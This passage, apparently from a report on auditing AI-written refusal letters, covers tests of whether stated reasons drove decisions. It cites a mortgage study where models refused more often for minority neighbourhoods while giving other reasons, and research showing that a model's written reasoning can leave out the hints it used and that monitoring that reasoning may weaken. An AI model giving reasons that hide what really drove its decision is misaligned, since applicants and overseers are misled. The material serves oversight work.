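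A complete list can also misstate why an application was refused. If a model refused Dana because of her income and didn't use her savings in the decision, "we refused you because of your income and your savings" is false, even though both rules bar her. In credit, it would also conflict with the lender's duty to give only the factors it actually considered. The office can state the reason for the refusal first and then list the other bar separately: "We refused your application because your income is over the limit. Your savings are also over the limit, and would prevent approval if you applied again."

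## Checking that the stated reason drove the decision

A complete rule base can list every ground for refusing Dana, but it doesn't record which one the model used. In one version of her case, the model's letter cited only her income of $2,300, which was over the $2,000 limit, but the model would have refused her anyway because of an old note about an overpayment. That letter passes every check described so far, because the checks use only the letter, the file and the rules, which are the same whether or not the model relied on the note.

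To check whether the stated reason drove the decision, a tester has to change the file and rerun whatever made the decision. This is easy with a rule engine, which can usually also log the rules it applied. If a caseworker made the decision and a model wrote the letter afterwards, the decision can't be rerun, so the best evidence is a record of the reasons made when the case was decided. If a model made the decision, a tester can rerun it as often as necessary, provided the office has kept the same model version, prompt and documents.

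### Changing the file

The obvious test is to change the fact cited in the letter. If the tester lowers Dana's income to $1,500, so that no rule bars her, and the model still refuses her, her income can't have been the whole reason. The tester can also leave her income alone and change something the letter doesn't mention, for example by deleting the note. If the model then approves her, the note affected the refusal.

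Either test can mislead when used alone. Here are four ways a model might treat a file like Dana's:

| How the model decides | Income cut to $1,500, note kept | Income still $2,300, note deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses for high income only | Approves | Refuses |
| Refuses for the note only | Refuses | Approves |
| Refuses for either one | Refuses | Refuses |
| Refuses only if both are present | Approves | Approves |

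All four models refuse Dana at first and could write the same letter about her income. The tester can tell all four apart only by running two tests. If the tester changes only the income, a model that needs both facts to refuse gives the same result as one that uses income alone. If the tester deletes only the note, a model that refuses for either fact gives the same result as one that uses income alone.

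A real file contains far more than two facts, and the tester has to guess which of the unmentioned ones to change. Deleting the note may not be enough if the bank statements still show Dana repaying the money. Changes also have to be consistent. If her income line says $1,500 but her payslips add up to $2,300, the model may refuse her because the file contradicts itself. The size of the change matters too. To test whether the model is applying the $2,000 limit, an income of $1,990 is better than $1,500, because a model with a stricter limit might approve her at $1,500 and refuse her at $1,990.

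Models can also change their answers for irrelevant reasons, such as a difference in wording. The tester should therefore first rerun the unchanged file a few times. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a method for filtering out cases dominated by noise, which reduces how much those cases distort the results of tests like these.

A tester can also deal with noise by comparing refusal rates across many matched cases. The tester makes the same change to hundreds of files, or finds real applicants who are alike except for one trait. Random reversals should go both ways about equally often, so a clear imbalance is good evidence that the trait matters. But a difference in rates doesn't identify which letters are false, and it can have another cause if the cases don't match well. For example, people with overpayment notes may have more gaps in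 their records than people without them.

### What "because" claims

Even with perfect test results, people can disagree about whether a letter is faithful. "We refused you because of your income" could mean that her income was enough for a refusal by itself, or that the model would have approved her if her income had been lower. If the model refuses on either fact alone, the first claim is true and the second is false, while the reverse holds if it needs both facts.

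Researchers have turned both readings into scores. Shanklin and colleagues compare several, including these two, where *s* is the probability that the model assigns to its decision:

Sufficiency = *s*(whole file) − *s*(only the cited facts)

Comprehensiveness = *s*(whole file) − *s*(everything except the cited facts)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the cited facts alone support the decision almost as strongly as the whole file does. For comprehensiveness, higher is better, since a high score means the decision loses support when those facts are removed. The two scores can provably rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

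Suppose Dana's file contains her income, the note and a missed interview, and the note counts heavily against her in the model's decision mainly when she has also missed an interview. Given the whole file, the model has a 95% probability of refusing her.

| Explanation | Probability with only this fact | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without this fact | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
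|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her income | 70% | 25 points | 90% | 5 points |
| The note | 20% | 75 points | 75% | 20 points |

Income is the more faithful explanation by the sufficiency score, while the note is more faithful by comprehensiveness. Both measurements are correct because they test different claims.

Credit scoring has the same difficulty. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure starts with the profile of an approved applicant and switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values. It records how much each switch raises the predicted risk, averages each factor's increase over every possible order of switching, and names the factors with the highest averages.

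In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk, but only when they occur together. The points are log-odds, a scale for the probability of default. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Whichever of credit history and credit use comes second in the order gets all 4 points, so each averages 2. A notice with two reasons would then list the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If a credit bureau had misreported the person's credit use, the notice would give the person no reason to check it.

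Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this example, but it fails when two factors are each enough for a penalty. Changing only one then has no effect, so both are ranked as if they didn't matter. Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of a credit notice supports comparing the applicant with someone who was barely approved, but they leave open how to divide the effects of factors that interact.

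Benefits letters are easier, because one ground is usually enough for refusal under the rules. The letter implies that the stated ground was enough by itself, and the applicant will probably also assume that fixing it would have helped. It would be reasonable to test both claims and report them separately, since a single faithfulness score could hide a failure of either one.

### The same mortgage in two neighbourhoods

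In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used matched cases to test four small open models on mortgage applications. They took applications that lenders had refused in 2023 in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. All came from census tracts where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. For each application, they found a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% White and had a similar average income relative to the area.

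Each model assessed every application twice, once with each neighbourhood. The applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value) stayed the same. Only the neighbourhood's relative income and minority percentage changed. The model approved or refused the loan, and if it refused, it chose from nine standard reason codes that lenders use to report refusals.

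There were 8,373 pairs. The table shows the refusal rates for the 373 pairs with Hispanic tracts in New York, which had the largest gap, and each model's average gap across 15 combinations of state and group.

| Model | Refused, Hispanic tract in New York | Refused, matched White tract | Average gap, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 34.0% | 12.0 points |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 50.4% | 37.3% | 8.8 points |
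| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 54.2% | 4.1 points |
| Mistral-7B | 20.9% | 20.9% | 0.6 points |

Llama-3.1-8B refused 77 more of the 373 applications when they came from the Hispanic tract, a gap of 20.6 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the neighbourhood affected its decisions. The minority percentage is the most likely cause, but tract income also differed slightly within the pairs and could explain a small part of the gap.

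A rule check would probably miss a refusal that depended on the applicant's neighbourhood. Suppose a lender's policy allows a refusal if debt payments exceed 43% of income, but lets the underwriter approve up to 50% if the rest of the application is strong. An applicant's ratio is 47%. The model sees two versions of the application that differ only in neighbourhood. It approves the one from the White tract and refuses the one from the Hispanic tract, giving the debt-to-income ratio as its reason. A rule base would confirm that reason because 47% is over 43%, though the same reason applies equally to the version the model approved. The policy also permits the approval, so both decisions would pass the check.

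If the policy had a strict limit of 43%, a check on approvals would flag the loan in the White tract. The refusal would still pass, so somebody would find the unequal treatment only by comparing the two decisions.

The models' reasons also differed between versions. In the New York pairs where Llama-3.1-8B refused both versions of an application, it cited collateral for 39.7% of the Hispanic-tract versions and 25.4% of the White-tract versions, even though the loan-to-value ratio, the application's direct measure of collateral, was identical. Mistral-7B refused the two versions equally often in New York, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found no difference between them, but it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic-tract version and 2.56 for the White-tract version.

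Comparing these reasons with the file would catch some of them. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history in 52.6% of the refusals for Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9% of those for the matched White tracts. The prompt contained no credit history, so the reason was unsupported in both cases. The gap is evidence of unequal treatment, but citing missing information in 45.9% of refusals would be alarming even without a gap.

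The models could not easily give a faithful reason in this test, because none of the nine codes refers to the neighbourhood. The nearest was "Other", which Mistral-7B chose for 51.3% of the Hispanic-tract versions in New York and 7.7% of the White-tract ones. That may have been more accurate than citing collateral, but it gives the applicant nothing to dispute. Real lenders show part of the same pattern. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the earlier study by Horowitz and colleagues found that lenders cited "Other" more often, and collateral less often, for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants.

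Telling the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics didn't reliably help. Llama-3.1-8B's average gap fell from 12.0 points to 5.6, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 4.1 to 4.6. Llama-3.1-8B also began to cite credit history significantly more often for the minority tracts in 10 of the 15 combinations, up from none before the instruction. An instruction like this can therefore change the stated reasons without removing all of the reliance on neighbourhood.

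The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't use the chat format each was trained on, which may have weakened especially the fairness instructions. The applications also lacked credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full file. A lender using a frontier model shouldn't assume gaps of this size, but it could run the same test on its own system quite cheaply.

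### Removing the stated obstacle

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) is the closest direct test of whether fixing the stated problem changes the answer. It changed the facts that the models gave as reasons, whereas the mortgage study changed a fact that the models' reasons couldn't mention. The paper covers clinical trials, where a patient has to meet written criteria much like those for a benefit.

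When a system found a patient ineligible, the researchers extracted its stated reasons. A language model then edited the patient's record to remove only those obstacles. A second model checked that the edit was coherent, removed the right obstacles and added no new ones. The original system then assessed the edited record, and the researchers counted how often it now found the patient eligible.

A clinician also reviewed 15 to 18 edits for each system, and the researchers used the results to correct the rates for invalid edits.

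| System | Decisions reversed | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 72.7% |
| TrialGPT, GPT-4.1 | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| Step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 | 59.5% | 67.3% |
| Criterion-by-criterion prompt, asked what would have to change, GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 55.8% |
| Criterion-by-criterion prompt, GPT-4.1 | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| ZSPM, GPT-4.1 | 26.6% | 24.1% |

In the uncorrected figures, the systems still refused in 35% to 73% of cases after the stated obstacle was gone. In those cases, a patient who had acted on the explanation would be refused again. Explicitly asking the model what would have to change helped only a little.

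Not all of these failures are unfaithful reasons. If a patient is too old for a trial and also takes a forbidden drug, a system might refuse because of age, report this accurately, and correctly refuse again because of the drug after the age is edited. The criteria for a valid edit ruled out new obstacles but not existing ones that the explanation had omitted. The rates therefore mix unfaithful reasons with incomplete ones, like the letter that left out Dana's savings. The second model screened each edited record from scratch, which may have removed some of the incomplete ones.

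A simpler explanation for ZSPM's very low rate is that it may also have been rejecting patients because of missing information. In one example, it rejected a man with a suspected blood clot in the lung and marked six criteria as unmet, mostly because his record didn't mention the relevant tests. The experiment removed only obstacles that the record supported, so its edits wouldn't have changed rejections based on missing information.

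The result also depends on which model edits and checks the records. The criterion-by-criterion prompt's rate was 48.9% with GPT-5 but 39.4% with GPT-4.1. Both models are well behind current ones, and the study gives little indication of how newer models would do.

A benefits office could run a cleaner version of this test. Much of Dana's file is figures and dates, so a program can make many of the edits without a language model. If the office has a complete rule base, it can also confirm that the edited file qualifies. If the model still refuses the claim, it has either misapplied the rules or relied on something outside them, and the office has good reason to investigate.

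### Letting the solver decide

The same paper proposes taking the decision away from the model to avoid the problem. In its system, VERDICT, a language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logic. A solver then makes the decision and works out the reasons from the same formulas, and a language model turns the result into readable text.

VERDICT marks each fact as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. If the criteria and the known facts can all be true together, the patient is eligible. Otherwise, the solver keeps the criteria fixed and looks for the fewest patient facts it must change to satisfy them. These facts are the reasons for ineligibility, and the paper calls them *pivotal conditions*.

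In Dana's case, the fixed criteria would be income of at most $2,000 and savings of at most $3,000. Her income is $2,300 and her savings are $500. The solver can satisfy both criteria by changing only the income, so it reports income. If her savings were $5,000, it would have to change both facts and would report both. The note about the overpayment can't influence the result, because no criterion refers to it.

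Within the logic, changing the pivotal conditions always reverses the decision. When the researchers translated each edited record again and ran the complete system on it, the decision reversed in 84.3% of cases. A bad edit or a bad translation could explain the remaining cases. The 84.3% rate is also uncertain because the clinician judged only seven of VERDICT's 15 reviewed edits valid. The corrected estimate is 80.9%, with a range of 56% to 95%, which overlaps the best prompt's range of 65% to 82%.

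The guarantee doesn't cover whether the formulas match the source documents. If the translator records Dana's income as $2,800 because of a misread payslip, VERDICT will refuse her and give that income as the reason. The stated reason will be the one that drove the decision, but the income figure will be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't cover the final letter. A model writes it and could leave out a reason or misstate a figure, so somebody still has to compare the letter with the solver's output.

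When neither the record nor a policy supplies a value for a fact, the solver looks for one that would make the patient eligible. VERDICT found one 65-year-old man eligible although the record confirmed little more than his age and sex, and it listed 12 items for staff to confirm at a visit. That is sensible for a trial that screens everyone in person. An office that pays benefits straight after the decision would need a different policy, and choosing that policy is a legal decision.

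A language model can also influence the result through its reading of an open-textured term. Suppose the rules bar people who left a job without good cause, and the translator has to decide whether Dana's reason was good enough. The overpayment note may sway it towards recording "no good cause". The solver will then correctly report that as the reason, but its report won't show the note's influence. The office would need to rerun the translator with and without the note to check for this, or have a caseworker make that judgement.

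Using a solver didn't reduce accuracy. With GPT-5-mini, on 363 cases with official human judgements, VERDICT had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for the best prompt-only system, and most of its errors involved missing information. VERDICT was also more consistent. Even when the researchers gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini verified facts and had already applied the policy on missing information to each criterion, the models' final decisions followed that policy only 71% to 81% of the time. There seems little reason to let a model make the final decision when it rests entirely on written rules.

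### Reading the model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but researchers have known for years that this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, so an office can't rely on it to mention the overpayment note. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

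In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) edited the model's written reasoning instead of the question, cutting it short or inserting mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer often changed on some tasks, but on others it mostly stayed the same, which suggests that the written steps weren't producing it.

Later models, trained to reason at length, had the same fault. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

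Written reasoning is still useful. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor catches more misbehaviour when it reads the model's reasoning than when it sees only the model's actions. It also found that this kind of monitoring generally works on frontier models, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning is usually more informative. If the model's reasoning on Dana's file included a line such as "the applicant has a previous overpayment, so be cautious", a reviewer would have very good reason to check whether the note affected the decision. But if the reasoning never mentions the note, that is only weak evidence that the model ignored it.

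This evidence is likely to get weaker. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text before further training could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post by draganover (December 5, 2026), collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

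A decision about Dana needs very little reasoning, so a current model could easily use the note without mentioning it. Deleting the note and rerunning the case is the better test for an office that can run only one, because it doesn't depend on whether the model mentions the note.

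## Finding the cause of a disagreement

A letter can fail a check and still be right, because the fault may lie in the file, the translation or the rule base. Suppose two people, both aged 34, apply for SNAP together, and their file lists pay of "$1,160 twice a month". A model writes: "We refused your application because your gross income is over the limit for two people." The checking program calculates a gross income of $2,320, compares it with the limit of $2,345, and reports that the rules contradict the letter. Seven different causes could produce that report:

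| Cause | What happened | Was the letter right? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rationale | Income is $2,320, but the household has too much in savings | No, though the refusal was |
| Wrong decision | Income is $2,320 and no rule bars the household | No, and neither was the refusal |
| Wrong or missing facts | The payslips show $1,260, and a clerk typed $1,160 | Yes, because income is $2,520 |
| Translation error | "Twice a month" meant every two weeks | Yes, because income is $2,513.72 |
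| Encoding error | The household also gets $100 a month in unemployment benefits, which the rule base wrongly leaves out | Yes, because income is $2,420 |
| Outdated rule | The limit rose from $2,292 in October 2026, and either the model or the program used the wrong month's figure | Only if the household applied in September |
| Open-textured term | One of them earned $100 from odd jobs last month, and the rule base doesn't treat it as "reasonably anticipated" | A caseworker has to decide |

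An office that rewrote the letter as soon as it saw the report would often replace a correct letter with a wrong one. A disagreement can also have several causes. For example, a clerk's typing error might hide that the program also used the wrong month's limit.

### Contradicted, or not proved

If the couple's pay were missing from the file, the program could report only that it had not proved the letter's claim. The same applies if the program can't translate the letter or its translations differ. None of these results is a disagreement, and their causes usually differ from those of a contradiction.

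In a case from Zhao and colleagues, eligibility depended on whether the applicant's father had received treatment and had probably been discharged for a disability. The file mentioned only that he had served in the army and lost a leg. The model guessed that he was "likely discharged", then correctly concluded that there was not enough evidence. Comparing the model's decision with the correct one would not reveal the guess, because the decisions match. A rule check can't contradict the guess either, because nothing in the file conflicts with it. The guess is still a fault in the rationale, and the correct verdict on it is "not proved".

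An experiment by Bayless and colleagues suggests why some claims go unproved. They had a model revise its answers about six businesses' policies, using feedback from the Amazon system. After three rounds, the system classified 43.9% of the answers as valid, up from 10.8%. Most of the gain came from answers that had been consistent with the rules but not entailed by them, because the model could add the missing condition. Revision helped much less when the system had no translation or had conflicting ones. Those cases usually required a new term or a clearer definition in the rule base rather than a rewritten answer. The system that gave the feedback also judged the revised answers, so the experiment is better evidence of why answers failed validation than of how much they improved.

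### The cheapest test first

The tests for these causes differ enormously in cost. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, the solver took less than 10 milliseconds per case. Three model translations take the Amazon system 5 to 15 seconds on average, while correcting one airline's encoded refund policy took a person several hours. It therefore makes sense to start with the solver and leave the lawyer until late:

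| Step | Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solver: test the rules and the file without the letter | They conflict | Wrong facts if the facts conflict with each other, otherwise probably an encoding error |
| 2 | Solver: repeat the check with the previous and next versions of the rules | The verdict changes | An outdated rule |
| 3 | Solver: set each open-textured term both ways | The verdict changes | An open-textured term |
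| 4 | Model: look for missing or conflicting facts in the text of the file | It finds some | Wrong or missing facts |
| 5 | Model: translate the letter and the facts again | The translations differ | A translation error |
| 6 | Caseworker: compare the program's facts with the letter, the file and the original documents | They don't match | A translation error if the file is right, wrong facts if it isn't |
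| 7 | Specialist: read the provisions named in the conflict next to the law | The code is wrong | An encoding error |
| 8 | Solver: test whether the rules and the whole file entail the refusal | They entail it | A wrong rationale |
| | | They contradict it | A wrong decision |

Step 8 takes almost no effort, but it comes last because its result depends on the facts, the translation and the rules all being right. If the rules neither entail the refusal nor contradict it, the rule base can't show whether the decision was wrong. For example, it may lack one of the grounds for refusal.

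In the couple's case, step 2 would change the verdict, because $2,320 is over September's limit of $2,292. Which side used the wrong limit depends on when the couple applied. If they applied in September, the program used a limit that was not yet in force. If they applied in October, the model used one that had expired, and the letter is wrong.

Step 4 is needed even though the solver checks for conflicting facts in step 1, because the solver receives only what the translator enters. If a file lists two different household sizes, the translator may enter only one of them, and the solver will find no conflict.

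Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, found that models readily ignore conflicting statements. They took 91 tax calculations from the SARA cases and made defective copies. In 78 copies they removed a figure the calculation needed, such as a person's income. In 108 they added a statement about marriage, filing status or dependants that contradicted one already there. They told six models to give the tax owed, or to give no answer if the facts didn't determine it.

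In one case, Alice earned $39,212 and she and Bob file separately. GPT-5 mini correctly calculated a tax of $6,621. It gave no answer when the researchers removed the income, but when they instead added a contradictory statement that the couple file jointly, it returned $6,621 again without flagging a problem. When the facts contained a contradiction, the four models that were most accurate on the original cases gave roughly the original answer 63% to 76% of the time and declined to answer at most 15% of the time.

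When the same models were asked instead whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, those four flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Using this check to block answers lowered accuracy on the original cases by at most about five percentage points for any of the six models. These models are no longer current, and the contradictions were more obvious than most in real files. Still, asking a model one extra question takes very little time and can reveal a bad fact before a lawyer spends an hour on the rules.

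AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, a guide for customers of the commercial version of the Amazon system, also advises checking the translation before the rules. It says the logic is usually right, and that fixing a term's description is quicker and less risky than changing a rule. Some faults are easy to recognise. If "2 years" of service becomes 2 in a field that counts months, the translation has the right term but the wrong value. If one translation uses a field for tenure and another uses a field for months of service, the rule base has two fields for the same thing.

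The AWS guide covers failed tests, where the customer already knows the correct answer, so only the translation or the rules can be at fault. With a live letter, nobody knows the correct answer yet. A caseworker who assumes the letter is right may keep adjusting the translation until the conflict disappears.

Translation and encoding errors are also harder to tell apart than the table suggests. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports three kinds of failure in the evaluation of a system for tax cases. In the most basic kind, the system had no terms for some legal concepts, so it couldn't represent itemised deductions even when a case plainly stated them, and it consistently calculated too much tax. Translating the case again won't help until somebody adds the missing term to the rule base, even though this looks like a translation error because a fact in the text never reaches the solver.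 The other two kinds were unclear instructions about which terms have to appear together and mistakes in the code that applied the rules.

### Where VERDICT's 59 disagreements came from

VERDICT, the system in which a solver decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial, records the source of every fact it uses. That made its errors unusually easy to trace. With GPT-5-mini, it disagreed with the official labels on 59 of 363 pairs of patients and trials, and the researchers examined all 59 by hand:

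| Cause | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT and the labels treated missing information differently | 31 | 53% |
| The labels measured something broader than strict eligibility | 14 | 24% |
| Translation errors | 10 | 17% |
| Nobody could settle the criterion from a patient's record | 3 | 5% |
| The trial's inclusion criteria were missing from the input | 1 | 2% |

In the 31 cases at the top, VERDICT had translated the criteria correctly, but the patient's record lacked information needed to check them. The benchmark had no stated policy for such gaps, so it isn't clear that either VERDICT or the benchmark's label was wrong. In the next 14, the labels came from a search task, where a trial can be relevant to a patient who doesn't strictly qualify for it.

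Benefits offices could easily run into the same problem with labels. An office might test its checker against the reviews that produce SNAP's payment error rate, because those reviews already exist. But *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), from APHSA, an association of state human services agencies, lists application denials and problems with notices among the things the rate doesn't measure. The checker could therefore be right that a letter gave a false reason, and the reviewers could also be right that the payment was correct.

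Given the 53%, missing documents will probably cause many disagreements over benefits too. Suppose an applicant never sends a payslip, the deadline passes, and the office correctly refuses the application for lack of proof. Three rule bases with the same file and the same income limit could handle this differently. One that treats the blank as zero income may contradict the refusal, one that treats the income as unknown will report that it can't prove anything, and one that includes the rule on proof of income will confirm the refusal.

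Official policy on missing documents can change. In fiscal year 2022, the federal government changed how SNAP's reviewers treat a case when required proof is missing or entered incorrectly. APHSA's *Comment Letter on SNAP Quality Control 310 Handbook* (2023) argued that the change had harmed clients and raised states' error rates, and asked the government to reverse it. USDA's *Quality Control Review Schedule* (2019), the form reviewers fill in, has one code for a household that fails a condition of eligibility and another for one that fails a required process, such as returning a complete report. A checker should also distinguish the two, because someone refused for a missing form may well qualify.

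The percentages may well be different in a benefits office. The sample had only 59 disagreements, so the true share caused by missing information could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 65%. The patient records were short and synthetic, whereas real files are longer and often contain contradictions. Benefits programmes tend to have written rules about proof and deadlines, which should fill many of the gaps the benchmark left. VERDICT translated each trial's criteria automatically, while an office can have specialists vet one rule base and use it for every case.

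The main causes also seem to differ between areas of law. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) had models write both the rules and the facts of each case as Prolog programs, then examined hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. When the models had no examples to follow, wrong facts caused 52% of the failures in tax calculations, while applying the wrong rule caused 93.5% in housing law and 77.3% in immigration appeals. A vetted rule base should prevent many of the rule errors, so these figures don't predict an office's results either, but they are a good reason for each office to trace a sample of its own disagreements.

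### How many alarms are real

Suppose an office checks 10,000 rationales and 500 of them are bad (the 5% rate is an assumption). At its strictest setting, the Amazon system accepted 15.6% of good answers and 2.5% of bad ones. At those rates, the office would hold back about 8,500 rationales, 8,018 of them good and about 488 bad. Fewer than 6% of those held back would be bad.

A rationale picked at random would have a 5% chance of being bad, so being held back is almost no evidence against it. A higher acceptance rate helps, but slowly. The second row below uses the system's results with a single translation, the third uses its results on the airline policy after a person had corrected the rules, and the last is hypothetical:

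| Good rationales accepted | Bad rationales accepted | Held back | Share of those that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 2.5% | 8,506 | 5.7% |
| 31.7% | 4.2% | 6,968 | 6.9% |
| 45.5% | 0% (none of 18) | 5,678 | 8.8% |
| 90% (assumed) | 2.5% (assumed) | 1,438 | 34% |

Even a system that accepted 90% of good rationales would hold back about two good ones for every bad one. The difficulty is that "held back" covers everything the system didn't approve, including letters it couldn't translate and letters that left out a condition.

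Counting only contradictions as alarms should give a much better ratio. If the system finds contradictions in 60% of the bad rationales and, by mistake, in 2% of the good ones, the office gets 300 true alarms and 190 false ones. Then 61% of its alarms are real, and staff investigate 490 letters instead of 8,506. Both rates are assumptions. The 60% is roughly the share of bad answers in Bayless and colleagues' main test set that directly conflicted with the rules (103 of 173), and it assumes that the system would catch every such conflict.

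The other 200 bad rationales would raise no alarm. Most should still be among the unproved rationales, so the office can't treat "no alarm" as approval. The letter that cited a man's job at Target would be in this group.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often the rules wrongly contradict good rationales. If that rate were 10% instead of 2%, there would be 950 false alarms and only 24% of alarms would be real. A single encoding error in a common provision could raise the rate this much, and it would be hard to recognise from any one letter.

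### Patterns across many cases

Looking at many disagreements together can reveal a cause that no single case would. SNAP's reviewers already make this possible by coding each error on a form, which records the part of the case affected, the nature of the error, its cause, how the reviewer discovered it and when it occurred. One code covers failing to convert pay to a monthly amount correctly, the error in the case of the couple's paydays, and another covers applying the wrong limit on savings. A log of disagreements could use the same fields and add the provisions in conflict, the version of the rules, and the versions of the models that wrote and translated the letter.

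If one provision keeps appearing in contradictions, the office should check its encoding first. VERDICT notes that a single misread criterion affects every patient considered for that trial, and an encoded benefits rule can affect far more people. But common provisions will appear often anyway, so the office also needs to know how often each provision appears in all letters. USDA's guide for state agencies recommends a similar comparison between the cases that contain an error and the whole caseload. If the gross income test appears in 60% of contradictions and 60% of all letters, its frequency is not unusual. If the exception for elderly members appears in 30% of contradictions and 3% of letters, a specialist should read that rule next.

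The specialist may find that the rule is right and the model keeps misapplying it. *Confidently Wrong* found that frontier models mishandle exemptions and alternative ways of qualifying. If someone can qualify either by passing a test or through a medical exemption, the exemption should be enough even if they failed or never took the test. A solver always applies an "or" correctly, but someone still has to confirm that the law contains it.

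If disagreements cluster in one group of applicants, that suggests a problem with the model or the data. The model may be treating the group differently, as in the mortgage study, or the group's files may have more gaps. VERDICT warns that patients with sparse records are not a random sample, because record-keeping varies with language, insurance and continuity of care. In a benefits office, people paid in cash may have fewer payslips on file. The office can compare how often each group's files lack a document, then rerun matched files that differ only in the group. It should also check whether a special rule applies to the group, since a badly encoded rule for students will produce a cluster of disagreements among students.

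When disagreements start or cluster on one date, a rule change is the most likely cause. *QC Policy Memo 26-02*, from FNS, the federal agency that oversees SNAP, gives a recent example. A lapse in federal funding from October 1 to November 12, 2025, disrupted November's benefits, and circumstances changed so quickly that states had trouble issuing the correct amounts. FNS let reviewers exclude errors caused by using the wrong maximum benefit for that month. Someone who saw only a jump in November errors might have blamed the caseworkers or their software.

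An office may have installed a new model or changed a prompt around the same date as a rule change. It can usually tell which change caused the errors by sorting the cases once by the month the benefit covers and once by the date of the letter. Errors from the rule change should depend on the benefit month, even if the office decided the case much later, while errors from the new model or prompt should depend on the date of the letter, regardless of the benefit month.

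## What a disagreement should trigger

When the checking program contradicts the letter about the couple's $1,160 pay, the office should hold the letter unchanged until it finds out why. The next step depends on which of the seven causes it finds.

If a clerk mistyped the pay, the office corrects the file and reruns both the decision and the check, because whoever made the decision may also have used the wrong figure. If the couple have too much in savings, the refusal stands and only the reason needs replacing. If no rule bars them, someone with the authority to approve benefits has to reverse the decision. If the disagreement depends on whether the $100 from odd jobs counts, a caseworker has to decide and write down why. If it came from a translation error, the office can send the letter, preferably after rewording the phrase that misled the translator.

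A mistake in the rule base takes much more work, because the office has to repair the rule and then find everyone else it affected, including some people whose letters passed the check. If the rule base leaves out unemployment benefits, it wrongly contradicts the couple's refusal, and it also confirms approvals for households that are over the limit.

### Who bears the delay

If the couple already receive SNAP, their benefits continue during a week of checking. But a week's delay to a first application may leave them short of food, and they would have no decision to appeal yet.

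Tennessee Justice Center's *Litigation* describes two lawsuits against the state over delays in benefits. *Wilson v. Gordon*, filed in 2014, concerned slow decisions on Medicaid applications, many from people with urgent medical needs. The case forced the state to process applications on time and let applicants appeal delays. In *Bull v. Carter*, eleven families and a nonprofit complained of delays and errors in Tennessee's SNAP programme. A federal court let all their claims go ahead in August 2025.

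A hold meant to protect someone can still fail. Kerry Vaughn appealed in May 2019 when TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, wrongly moved to end her coverage. TennCare agreed to continue it during the appeal, but when she tried to book a ride to her doctor, the transport company's records showed no coverage for her, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). An office that holds a letter therefore also has to stop the cut-off in every system that would carry it out.

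Legal deadlines keep running during a hold, so the office needs a shorter deadline of its own. If a letter would end a benefit, the office can take as long as it needs to find the cause of the disagreement, provided the benefit continues. For a new application, it would be better to give a caseworker a day or two to look for the cause, and then have the caseworker decide from the original documents without waiting for anyone to fix the checker.

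### Should refusals face a stricter check?

An office could demand more proof for a refusal than for an approval. It might send an approval unless the rules contradict it, but send a refusal only if the rules and the cited facts entail it.

The main argument for this is that wrongful refusals are harder to discover. Wrongful approvals lose an office money, and auditors look for them. Someone wrongly refused may believe the letter and give up, and SNAP's main payment error rate leaves such people out. The harm can also be impossible to undo, even if coverage is later restored. TennCare wrongly ended coverage for DiJuana Davis and her five children in August 2019, and she couldn't have a medically necessary operation on time, though TennCare had already approved it.

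However, a wrongful approval can hurt the person who receives it. A household may have to repay benefits, and a borrower may get a loan they can't afford. A lenient check on approvals would also miss favouritism, such as a model approving an application from a White neighbourhood that it would refuse from a Hispanic one. And if refusing someone takes more work than approving them, a busy office may leave doubtful applications pending. That could be worse for the applicant than a prompt refusal, which they could appeal.

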